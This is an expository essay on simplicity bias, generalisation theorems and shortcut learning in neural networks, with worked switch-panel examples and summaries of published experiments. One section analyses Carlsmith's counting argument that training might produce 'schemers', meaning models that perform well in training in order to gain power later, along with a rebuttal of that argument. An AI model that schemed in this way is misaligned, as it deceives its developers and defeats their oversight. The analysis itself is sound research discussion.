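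We can calculate the share of weight settings only for a particular network. Consider a very small network that treats each switch as +1 if on and −1 if off, multiplies each value by a weight, and outputs "lit" if the total is positive. Suppose we draw its three weights at random between −1 and 1, and discard every draw that gets a training example wrong. One-sixth of the remaining draws compute the one-switch rule for switch 1, because the weight on that switch is positive and larger than the other two put together. One-eighth compute the majority rule. None compute the odd rule, which this network cannot express. If we draw the weights from a bell curve instead, the shares change to about 22 and 9 per cent, so this measure also depends on the distribution we choose.

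Program length is the most general of the four. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in a chosen programming language. A simplicity-weighted forecast gives each rule that fits the data a weight of 2^−K(f). No procedure can calculate K exactly for every rule, so researchers use substitutes such as file-compression algorithms. With three switches, the one-switch rule probably has the shortest program in most languages. But with 1,023 switches, the program needs 10 bits to specify which switch to look at. Programs for the majority and odd rules don't need those bits. If the programs are otherwise equally long, each one-switch rule gets 1/1,024 of the majority rule's weight.

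| Measure, for 1,023 switches | One-switch rule | Majority rule | Odd rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, compared with the majority rule | 10 bits longer | – | equal |
| Inputs used | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Average number of flips that change the answer | 1 | about 26 | 1,023 |
| Share of weight settings, compared with the majority rule | about 20 times as large | – | none |

The last row assumes the same small network with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1. Three of the measures now favour the one-switch rule over the majority rule, but program length favours the majority rule by a factor of about a thousand. If a network followed the majority rule, a researcher using program length could report that the simplicity view had passed, while a researcher using one of the three other measures could report that it had failed.

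All 1,023 one-switch rules fit the training data. Each has only 1/1,024 of the majority rule's weight, but together they have almost as much weight as the majority rule. Identifying the most likely single rule therefore doesn't establish which kind of rule is most likely.

### Changing the description language

The 10-bit gap depends on the programming language. This is a numerical version of Goodman's "grue" problem. Suppose a new language has a short built-in command for the one-switch rule, which shortens that rule's program by 15 bits and leaves the majority rule's program unchanged. The one-switch program was 10 bits longer than the majority program, so the one-switch rule had 1/1,024 of the majority rule's weight. Its program is now 5 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵, or 32, times the majority rule's weight.

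The standard defence is that switching languages lengthens the shortest program for any rule by at most the length of an interpreter, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if an interpreter comes first. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a post from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes this added length as typically small for the languages people would normally consider. With enough data, examples that contradict a rule outweigh any fixed advantage a language gives it. But a thousand more examples with every switch on would not help to choose between the one-switch and majority rules, since both fit those examples. When rules differ only outside the training distribution, the choice between them may depend entirely on the language.

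A more promising response is to let the network supply the language. Goodfire treats the share of weight settings as a description length, roughly the number of bits needed to pick out the settings that compute a function:

length = log₂(volume of all settings / volume of settings that compute f)

Before any training examples, the one-switch rule has a share of 1/12 in the three-switch network and the majority rule has a share of 1/16, so their lengths are about 3.6 and 4 bits. The post uses such lengths to derive an error bound that also holds for new distributions.

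This removes the arbitrary choice of language, but the new lengths may differ from those in any ordinary language. Goodfire conjectures that programs can imitate a network's predictions with little added length, but thinks the reverse is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because many cannot simulate a general computer. For example, the odd rule can be written as a short program, but no setting of the small network's weights computes it.

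### Whether training follows the share of weight settings

A rule that occupies a larger share of the weight settings might turn up more often in training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability of getting a function by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data, as in the panel example. The other is the probability that training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at that function. SGD is the usual form of gradient descent, and it computes each step from a small batch of examples. Many papers treat SGD itself as a source of inductive bias, so the two probabilities could easily have differed.

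In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from a million random starting points to label images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave identical labels to all 100 test images. That leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. Almost no randomly drawn networks would fit all 10,000 training images, so they estimated the probability that one that did would compute a given function. For this they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide random networks.

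The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of test images on average, and the random-draw estimate was 1.61 per cent. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. The agreement was looser in experiments with a different loss function, for which they needed a cruder approximation.

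At least for small networks and binary labels, this was a severe test of the claim that the share of weight settings that produce a function largely determines whether training finds it. It did not test behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that agreed on those 100 test images would have counted as the same function even if they behaved differently on other inputs.

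A function produced by a large share of weight settings may not be simple in any other sense. Mingard and colleagues checked this by measuring the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Functions with higher probability tended to have a smaller fraction of such inputs and to make fewer errors.

### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation might be due to some other property of neural networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore varied the strength of the bias towards simple rules and observed how generalisation changed. Their task was in effect a panel of seven switches, which has 128 possible settings. A rule gives one of two answers for each setting, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They trained each network on 64 of the settings and tested it on the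 other 64. To measure a rule's complexity, they applied a compression algorithm to the ordered list of its 128 answers.

Mingard and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation function called tanh (an activation function is the simple operation that a layer applies after combining its inputs). Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens such a network's bias towards simple functions. When the target rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse than the others. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. For comparison, the researchers considered a learner that picks at random, with equal probability, from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. It did no better than chance on inputs outside the training data.

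The weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but it still failed because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, just as the number of one-switch rules cancelled their lower individual weight. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.9K, the functions of complexity 100 are together 2^(0.1 × 50), or 32, times as probable as those of complexity 50, and the gap keeps growing with K.

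Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples. They multiplied this by the probability that a randomly initialised network computes a function of a given complexity. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions SGD found, for several targets and training set sizes. By the criteria for testable theories, this is the best evidence for a simplicity view, because the researchers used an explicit measure, made a quantitative prediction and manipulated the supposed cause.

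The researchers found a similar pattern on standard image collections, though they could not calculate the full prediction there. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, and suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training procedure introduces.

### A simple feature that was less accurate

In the experiments described so far, simple rules were also good ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a simple rule need not be a good one. They also defined simplicity differently, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of a feature. One of their features needs a single straight cut to separate the classes. The others are "slabs", in which the two classes occupy alternating bands,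 so a slab with seven bands needs six cuts.

When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks used only the simplest. Shah and colleagues showed this by shuffling the values of one or more features across the examples, which removed any information those values carried about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to chance, while shuffling all the more complex slab features had no effect on their predictions, even in a dataset with 249 slabs and one simple feature. They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one above a truck. Several standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone.

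Then Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that it could give the right answer only 95 per cent of the time, while each slab still gave the right answer every time. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100 per cent accuracy on test data. Networks trained with it reached about 95 per cent, and shuffling showed that their predictions still did not depend on the slabs.

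This result fits a strong preference for simple features, but it contradicts the simplicity view as usually stated. The networks labelled between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of their training examples correctly, which is more than the noisy feature alone allows. They must have fitted many of the remaining examples in some other way, probably by memorising them. A single cut plus a long list of exceptions takes far more bits to describe than the six-cut rule, which fits all the data. So the networks did not find the simplest rule that fits. They apparently learned the simplest useful feature and separately fitted the examples it mislabels.

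How far this extends to natural data is uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). It is unclear how many cuts a network needs to classify an ordinary photograph by an animal's ears, or by cues such as texture.

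### Architectures with a different bias

Teney and colleagues found that a neural network's preference for simplicity depends on its activation function, so the preference is not inherent to neural networks. They tested untrained networks with random weights. With ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually every network computed a function of low complexity, whatever the number of layers or the size of the weights. Three measures of complexity (frequency, a similar measure based on polynomials, and compressibility) gave closely correlated results. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger.

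Two other standard components push networks towards simplicity. Residual connections, which let information skip a layer, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, stopped larger weights from increasing complexity. Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference between frequencies, whose random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. The tendency towards simple functions therefore seems to come from components that engineers kept because they worked.

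A simpler rule is not always better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design an activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. The algorithm repeatedly trained fresh networks and adjusted the function to improve their accuracy on data held back from training. For image classification the gains were small, and starting from ReLU the algorithm produced a function very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

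The new activation functions did clearly improve accuracy on the same images when the task was to output the label as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten categories. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions. Teney and colleagues then tried 16 datasets in table form, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, and found that the new activation functions closed the gap. The researchers' explanation is that a small change in a table entry, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

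These results make the simplicity view more precise but less general, since a forecast has to specify the architecture and even the output format. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) continues in this direction with a frequency-based measure that does not need specially designed datasets, and uses it to compare the role of the bias in different kinds of image task.

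Language models have been tested on inputs that really are outside the training distribution. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained models on artificial languages defined by two rules, then gave them prompts that already broke one rule and checked whether they still followed the other. In one language, every string starts with *b* and contains an even number of *a*'s. When a prompt started with *a*, LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step) still produced an even number of *a*'s 86 per cent of the time. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, did so 45 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent. Transformers did no better on prompts that broke neither rule, so they had apparently not learned the even-number rule.

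A very short program can check whether a string has an even number of *a*'s, and linguists' standard ranking puts this language in its simplest class. But the transformers did best on languages from the more complex classes. Mészáros and colleagues had warned that the ranking might be unrelated to how hard a language is for a network to learn. They also describe an ideal reasoner that would extend the simplest rules consistent with its training data, but no computer could run it.

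### The counting argument for scheming

The choice of measure also decides an argument about whether advanced AI systems will deceive their developers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument he examines is that training would probably produce a schemer because there are so many possible ones. In outline, it has four steps:

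1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, such as wanting to do the assigned task.
2. A schemer could earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, as long as performing well in training really would help it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably select a schemer.

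Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version. He argues that if there are many ways for a schemer to do well in training, we should assign scheming a substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply with a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalises well must compute one of a fairly specific set of functions, while a network that has merely memorised its training data can do anything on other inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise well, and by the same reasoning training should select one that overfits. But networks regularly generalise well, so it must be a mistake to infer that training will probably select a certain kind of function because there are more functions of that kind. In the seven-switch experiment, for example,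 only one of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data is right on every remaining setting. A learner that chose among these functions with equal probability did no better than chance, while real networks did far better on simple targets.

Defenders of the counting argument can answer that functions should not all get equal weight. If each function is weighted by its simplicity, each of the many overfitting functions has negligible weight, and the parallel argument for overfitting fails. The argument for scheming might survive, because a schemer need not be as complicated as a list of memorised answers.

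This answer implies that the number of possible goals makes no difference to the total weight of schemers, just as the number of switches made no difference on the panel. Suppose, for illustration, that a schemer might have any of 2²⁰, or about a million, long-term goals. With equal weights, schemers are favoured by a million to one over a single non-schemer. But if it takes 20 bits to specify a schemer's goal, each schemer's weight falls by a factor of 2²⁰, and the million schemers together weigh only as much as one model without those 20 bits.

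This leaves a comparison between the length of whatever all schemers have in common, such as the reasoning that connects a long-term goal to good performance in training, and the length of the specific goals that a non-schemer needs. If the schemers' common part is 5 bits longer, non-schemers are favoured by 32 to 1, and if it is 5 bits shorter, schemers are. In either case, a change of language that shortened the longer part by 15 bits would reverse the result. Some long-term goals may take fewer than 20 bits to specify, which would help the schemers. Carlsmith discusses this possibility but suspects that the differences are small, since a capable model would already represent many possible goals and would only need to point to one.

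| Measure | Verdict on scheming |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for every function that fits | Favours schemers, but also predicts overfitting |
| Program length | Depends on the language and on two lengths that nobody knows |
| Fewest inputs | Probably against schemers, if they must use extra cues to tell whether they are still in training |
| Lowest frequency | Probably against schemers whose behaviour changes abruptly when an opportunity appears |
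| Share of weight settings | Unknown |

The share of weight settings that produce a given function has the most experimental support as a predictor of what training finds, but those experiments started from random weights. Training that might produce a schemer would probably start from a pretrained model, for which the shares could be very different. The method for measuring the share also identifies a function by its answers on inputs like those in the training data. A schemer and a well-behaved model could give the same answers on all of these inputs, and the method would then count them as one function.

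## Theorems that cover new distributions

A theorem about generalisation sets an upper limit on the error rate of any network that meets certain conditions. Its terms are more exact than those of a theory stated in words, and no experiment can refute it because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. An experiment can, however, refute the separate claim that the theorem explains why real networks generalise. That claim is true only if real networks meet the conditions and the limit is low enough to rule out some possible error rates.

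### Capacity bounds and random labels

The classical theorems cover only new inputs from the training distribution. They have the form

test error ≤ training error + penalty

The penalty falls as the number of training examples rises. It grows with the network's capacity, which is roughly the variety of labellings it can fit. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible way if its weights are adjusted.

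Such a theorem can be true and explain nothing, as the random-label experiment described earlier showed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels with random ones but kept the network and training settings the same. Training error on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero, while test error was 90 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. The inequality can hold in this case only if the penalty is about 90 percentage points. But the penalty depends only on things that stayed the same, so it is just as large when the network trains on the correct labels. The network then makes few errors on test images, but the theorem guarantees only that it does no worse than guessing, so researchers call the bound vacuous.

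*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post about the experiment's influence, reports that memorising random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the real ones. It also explains why two ways of lowering the penalty failed. Some theorists had based the penalty on how much a trained network changes when one training example is removed. Their results held for any data, so the same argument applies. Others hoped that regularisation, such as discouraging large weights, would restrict networks to simpler functions. But Zhang and colleagues found that networks generalised well without regularisation and could still memorise many random labels when it was used.

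The argument does not apply to penalties that depend on the data, since these could be large for random labels and small for real ones. A commenter on the post replies that some newer theories do not rely on the VC dimension, and that one of them reproduces how networks generalise on handwritten digits.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

A theorem about OOD generalisation also needs a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. Ben-David and colleagues supplied one in 2007:

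ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the training distribution S, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new distribution T. The divergence d(S, T) measures how well the best classifier of the same family could tell which distribution an input came from. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any one classifier in the family could achieve, so a large λ means that no classifier in the family does well on both distributions.

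In the red pixel example, a classifier that uses only the top-left pixel can tell the old photographs from the new ones perfectly. The divergence is therefore at its maximum and the bound is vacuous, as Aaronson and colleagues point out. The bound could not be lower, because it has to hold for every classifier in the family, including *x* XOR *y*, which gets every yellow-pixel photograph wrong. Like the capacity bounds, this bound does not account for inductive bias.

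Researchers can avoid this by applying the bound to a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. If the network has learned to ignore the corner pixel, its features for red-pixel and yellow-pixel photographs will be similar, so the divergence will be small. The bound might then explain why some networks generalise better than others.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this on about 12,000 image classifiers, using three collections of images. One collection consists of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. They trained each network on some of the angles, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate, and tested it on an angle absent from training. They did the same with different groups of pictures in the other two collections.

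The networks' errors stayed within the bound, but usually far below it. The bound was loose because the divergence was large, even for networks that generalised well. λ was small, since a single classifier could have handled both distributions. For example, suppose two classes of points on a plane lie above and below a horizontal line, and the new points lie far to the right of the old ones. A vertical line separates new from old perfectly, so the divergence is large, but the horizontal line still classifies every point correctly.

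Vedantam and colleagues also checked whether the bound could at least rank the networks by their error on the new distribution. The table gives the rank correlations between the bound and the actual errors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Quantity used to rank the networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The full bound, in its most successful version | 0.51 |
| The same bound without λ | 0.15 |
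| Error on held-out data from the training distribution | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty of the network's answers on the new inputs | 0.73 |

The full bound did worse than its first term alone, presumably because changes in the divergence had little to do with the errors. Calculating λ also requires correct labels for the new inputs, and anyone who has those can measure the network's error directly. Without λ, the bound was almost useless for ranking. The uncertainty measure needs no labels and did best overall, although no theorem supports it and it beat the first term only on the rotated digits.

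Developers can lower the divergence by training a network to produce similar features for the two distributions. But Vedantam and colleagues cite work showing that this can raise λ.

### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues compare the two distributions only on the features that matter. Suppose each input has n features, and the correct rule f depends on at most k of them. The learned rule h also depends on at most k features, and it fits every training example. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. Their theorem requires a number of training examples m of at least

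m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules when restricted to k features. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, h agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs from any distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way. The term k log n is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter. It is a low price, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

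The set A must include the features that the learned rule uses as well as those that determine the right answer. If the network has learned *x* XOR *y*, A includes the corner pixel, whose colour has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Keeping each feature as common as before is also not enough. Suppose half of the training photographs show cats, all of them indoors, and the other half show dogs, all of them outdoors. A network that classifies by background alone gets every training photograph right. In the new photographs, half the animals are still cats and half the scenes are still indoors, but animal and background are unrelated, so the network is right only half the time. This does not violate the theorem, because the joint distribution of animal and background has changed.

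A second version of the theorem allows the distributions to differ somewhat on A. Any event involving those features with probability at least ε in the new distribution must have had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples required grows roughly as 1/r, so at r = 0.1 the network needs a little over ten times as many. If a substantial share of the new inputs have combinations of relevant features that never occurred in training, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore covers new distributions only if anything completely new about them involves only features that neither rule uses.

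An ordinary network would rarely meet the theorem's conditions, so it could hardly violate the theorem. An image classifier probably depends at least slightly on every pixel, if only because changing any one of them would tip some borderline photograph into the other class. If so, A contains all the pixels, and the theorem covers no more than the classical theorems do. Aaronson and colleagues have another version for rules that depend on the input only through a few weighted sums of features, and these sums may involve every pixel. For the family of rules they analyse, the number of examples required grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

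They illustrate the idea with logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. The model used 2024 census data to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on Californians and tested it on Texans, and varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 columns it uses. The accuracies below give equal weight to the two income groups.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
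|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy on Texans fell by more than nine points while accuracy on Californians barely changed. The larger models also used columns that differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues call this only an association. They compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and nobody knows which columns the correct rule uses. Probably no rule predicts income perfectly, in which case their bound again includes λ.

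### Bounds on total error

Algorithmic information theory (AIT), the study of program length, has error bounds that do not require examples to come independently from one distribution. The post by Goodfire adapts one of these bounds to neural networks and makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Its title also refers to singular learning theory (SLT), which describes Bayesian learning in neural networks but does assume that all examples come independently from one distribution.

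The learner in this bound is not a single trained network. It averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, counts those that have predicted well so far more heavily, and updates after every example. Its error on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit. For any chosen weight setting w and any tolerance ε,

learner's total error ≤ total error of w + nε + length

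Here n is the number of examples, and the length is the one defined in the previous section, applied to the settings that match w. A setting matches w if its predictions are within ε of w's on every possible input. The bound holds because the matching settings make up a fraction 2^−length of the learner's initial average, so the learner can lose at most that factor compared with them.

In the three-switch network, the rule "lit when switch 1 is on" is about 3.6 bits long. If this rule is correct, the learner's total error cannot exceed about 3.6 bits, whichever panels it sees and in any order. The learner can therefore give the right answer a probability of one half or less no more than three times.

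But the bound does not limit when these errors occur. Suppose the first panel has every switch on, and the next thousand have every switch on or every switch off. The learner's error is 1 bit on the first panel, because "lit" and "dark" are equally likely at the start, and zero on the rest. The next panel is unfamiliar, with only switch 1 on. The settings that fit all the earlier panels predict different answers for it, and together they give the correct answer, "lit", a probability of only 5/12, so the learner assigns the wrong answer a higher probability. All of the remaining 2.6 bits of error can occur after the change, even after a million familiar panels, because those panels contain no information about the unfamiliar ones.

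An error of 2.6 bits is harmless, but the length for a large network could be enormous. If the length were a million bits and the learner had made 50,000 bits of error in training, the bound would allow another 950,000 bits of error immediately after the change.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, show what determines how much error can still come. They study Solomonoff's predictor, an ideal learner that averages over all computable predictors and weights each by 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff's original result limits its total error to about K(μ) bits, where μ is the process that generates the data. After the learner has observed data x, the limit on its future error is, apart from a constant,

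K(μ | x) + K(number of observations in x)

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that can use x as an input. Suppose the data are one random-looking picture of 512 by 512 pixels, repeated forever. The original bound permits about 6.3 million bits of error. After a single picture, the new bound is close to zero, because the picture contains everything there is to know about the sequence.

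The error that can follow a change of distribution depends on how much information the earlier data left out. If the earlier data reveal the rule and it still applies, there will be little error. If the new inputs follow a rule that the earlier data did not reveal at all, the learner may make all the errors involved in learning that rule at once.

Both bounds assume that the learner keeps learning from correct answers, but developers commonly fix a network's weights before releasing it. If the three-switch learner stopped updating after the familiar panels, it would give "lit" a probability of 5/12 every time it saw the unfamiliar one, and its total error would grow without limit. Gradient descent also doesn't average over all weight settings. Mingard and colleagues found evidence that it often favours the same functions as averaging would, but that evidence does not extend to unfamiliar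 inputs.

For the bound to be low, some weight setting with a short length must also predict the data well. The Goodfire post leaves open why so many real problems can be predicted efficiently. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues more broadly that the theory does not explain generalisation in neural networks.

### An ideal reasoner that stops learning

Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal reasoner that is a version of Solomonoff's predictor, except that it stops learning before the test. It considers every computable way of predicting the next token after any prompt, including prompts that could never occur in training. Each predictor starts with a weight of 2^−K, which the reasoner multiplies by the probability that the predictor gave to the training data. Given an unfamiliar prompt, the reasoner averages the predictions using these fixed weights.

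In one of their artificial languages, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. The prompt *bbaab* already breaks the order rule, but adding one more *a* would still make the numbers equal. Suppose one program continues any prompt until the numbers are equal, and another does the same unless the order is wrong, in which case it stops immediately. The two fit the training data equally well. If the second program is 10 bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, however many training strings there are.

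Here the starting weights, and so the choice of programming language, determine the answer however much data there is, whereas with Solomonoff's original predictor, enough data make the starting weights irrelevant.

Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that real transformers resemble this reasoner. When they trained one on these strings, it first favoured strings with the *a*'s before the *b*'s, regardless of how many there were of each, and only later favoured strings that obeyed both rules. They consider the ordering rule simpler. This is not a severe test, because they did not calculate any program lengths. A network that first learned which tokens can follow each other would show the same progression.

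The transformers made the numbers equal on 66 per cent of the broken prompts, compared with 15 per cent by chance. In a similar language with equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, they did so on 19 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance. The theory doesn't predict either result, and no score could contradict it, because it describes how an ideal reasoner should complete such prompts rather than how a particular network will.

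### Which quantities can be measured

| Result | Can be measured or estimated for a trained network | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David bound | Error on the training distribution; divergence, from unlabelled new inputs | λ, without labels for the new inputs |
| Sparsity theorem | Which inputs affect the network's answers | Which features the correct rule uses, and so whether the distributions match on A |
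| Bound on the averaging learner's total error | Error of a chosen weight setting on labelled examples | The length, for a large network |
| Solomonoff-based reasoner | Nothing in the theory refers to a trained network | Program lengths in general, and so the reasoner's predictions |

The length in the third row is hard to measure because matching settings have to agree on every possible input. Goodfire notes that excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, may shorten the length. Researchers already use a sampling method to estimate a related quantity for the training distribution, but it is not known whether that method would work here.

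Researchers can also replace a quantity they cannot measure with one they can, as Mingard and colleagues did by using file compression instead of program length. The theorem then no longer guarantees the conclusion, which becomes a prediction that an experiment can refute. Vedantam and colleagues tested such a prediction when they dropped λ from the Ben-David bound and used the rest to rank networks, and the prediction failed.

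## The claim that networks rely on shortcuts

How well a network performs on a new distribution depends largely on which input features it uses, and the theorems above do not predict which ones it will use. According to the shortcut view, networks rely on shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training distribution but not elsewhere. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives the example of training photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network that identifies the animal by the background will do badly on cows in a desert.

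This definition can lead to a circular argument. Photographs contain many cues that correlate with the label, such as the background, the lighting and the animal's outline. If the network fails on cows in a desert, proponents of the shortcut theory can say that it had learned the background. If it succeeds, they can say that the background was too weak a cue. The theory predicts nothing unless its proponents specify before the test which cue the network will use.

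### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They hypothesise that networks rely on highly available cues more than the cues' predictivity justifies.

To set both properties before training, they manufactured the data. Each example starts as two numbers, a core cue z_c and a potential shortcut z_s. The sign of each number points to one of two classes. The core cue is right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut is right somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. A formula then spreads the two numbers over a list of 100 inputs:

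x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c are scale factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input, which should make it more available, but it does not change how often the shortcut is right.

The shortcut carries information, so some reliance on it is sensible. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier. They measure reliance on a grid of 900 inputs covering the combinations of the two cues, on a scale from −1 (core cue only) to +1 (shortcut only). If both cues are right 90 per cent of the time, the best classifier weighs them equally and agrees with each on 75 per cent of the grid, so its reliance is 0. In that case, a network that agrees with the shortcut on 90 per cent of the grid and with the core cue on 60 per cent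 has a reliance of 0.6 and a bias of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

When the two cues were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on this shortcut even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available cue, while networks without a nonlinear activation function had little bias.

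Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how availability and predictivity trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The rule relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. Under this rule, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product αμ, where α is the cue's availability and μ grows with its predictivity. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and about 0.25 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time, so the weaker cue would need about five times the availability to outweigh the stronger one.

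In a version with images, each cue was the colour of a shape, and the shape's size determined the cue's availability. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, preferred the larger shape even when its colour was somewhat less predictive. This was a fair test because the researchers chose the sizes in advance, and a network that relied only on predictivity would have shown no bias.

The claim is harder to test on natural images, because experimenters don't set the availability of the cues. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds in the Waterbirds dataset, where the background also tends to indicate the type of bird. The background influenced the networks more than its predictivity justified, and the researchers concluded that it must be more available than the bird. That inference is circular, because availability is supposed to explain the networks' reliance on the background.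 But they then tested it by making the background less available. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the type of bird.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a cue rose when the cue became more predictive, and that the measure missed a shortcut the network learned later than another one. Availability and predictiveness may therefore be hard to measure separately outside manufactured data.

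### Shortcuts when the right cue is easy

Nagarajan and colleagues show that shortcuts can matter even when the intended cue is reliable and simple.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the first input be the animal's shape, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the second be the background, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape is always right, and background is right for 95 per cent of the photographs. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives the background 0.9 times as much weight as the shape (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9). A cow on sand then scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the model only just classifies it as a cow. If we make the background more available by coding it as +2 and −2, the first step gives it 1.8 times the weight of the shape. The same cow then scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, and the model classifies it as a camel.

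With more training, the few cows on sand reduce the background's relative weight. After unlimited training only the shape would count, but real training stops before then. Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a statistical skew. They also identify a geometric skew, which causes reliance on the shortcut even after unlimited training. This happens because a classifier that uses the background for most examples needs the shape only for the exceptions, and can often fit the data with smaller weights.

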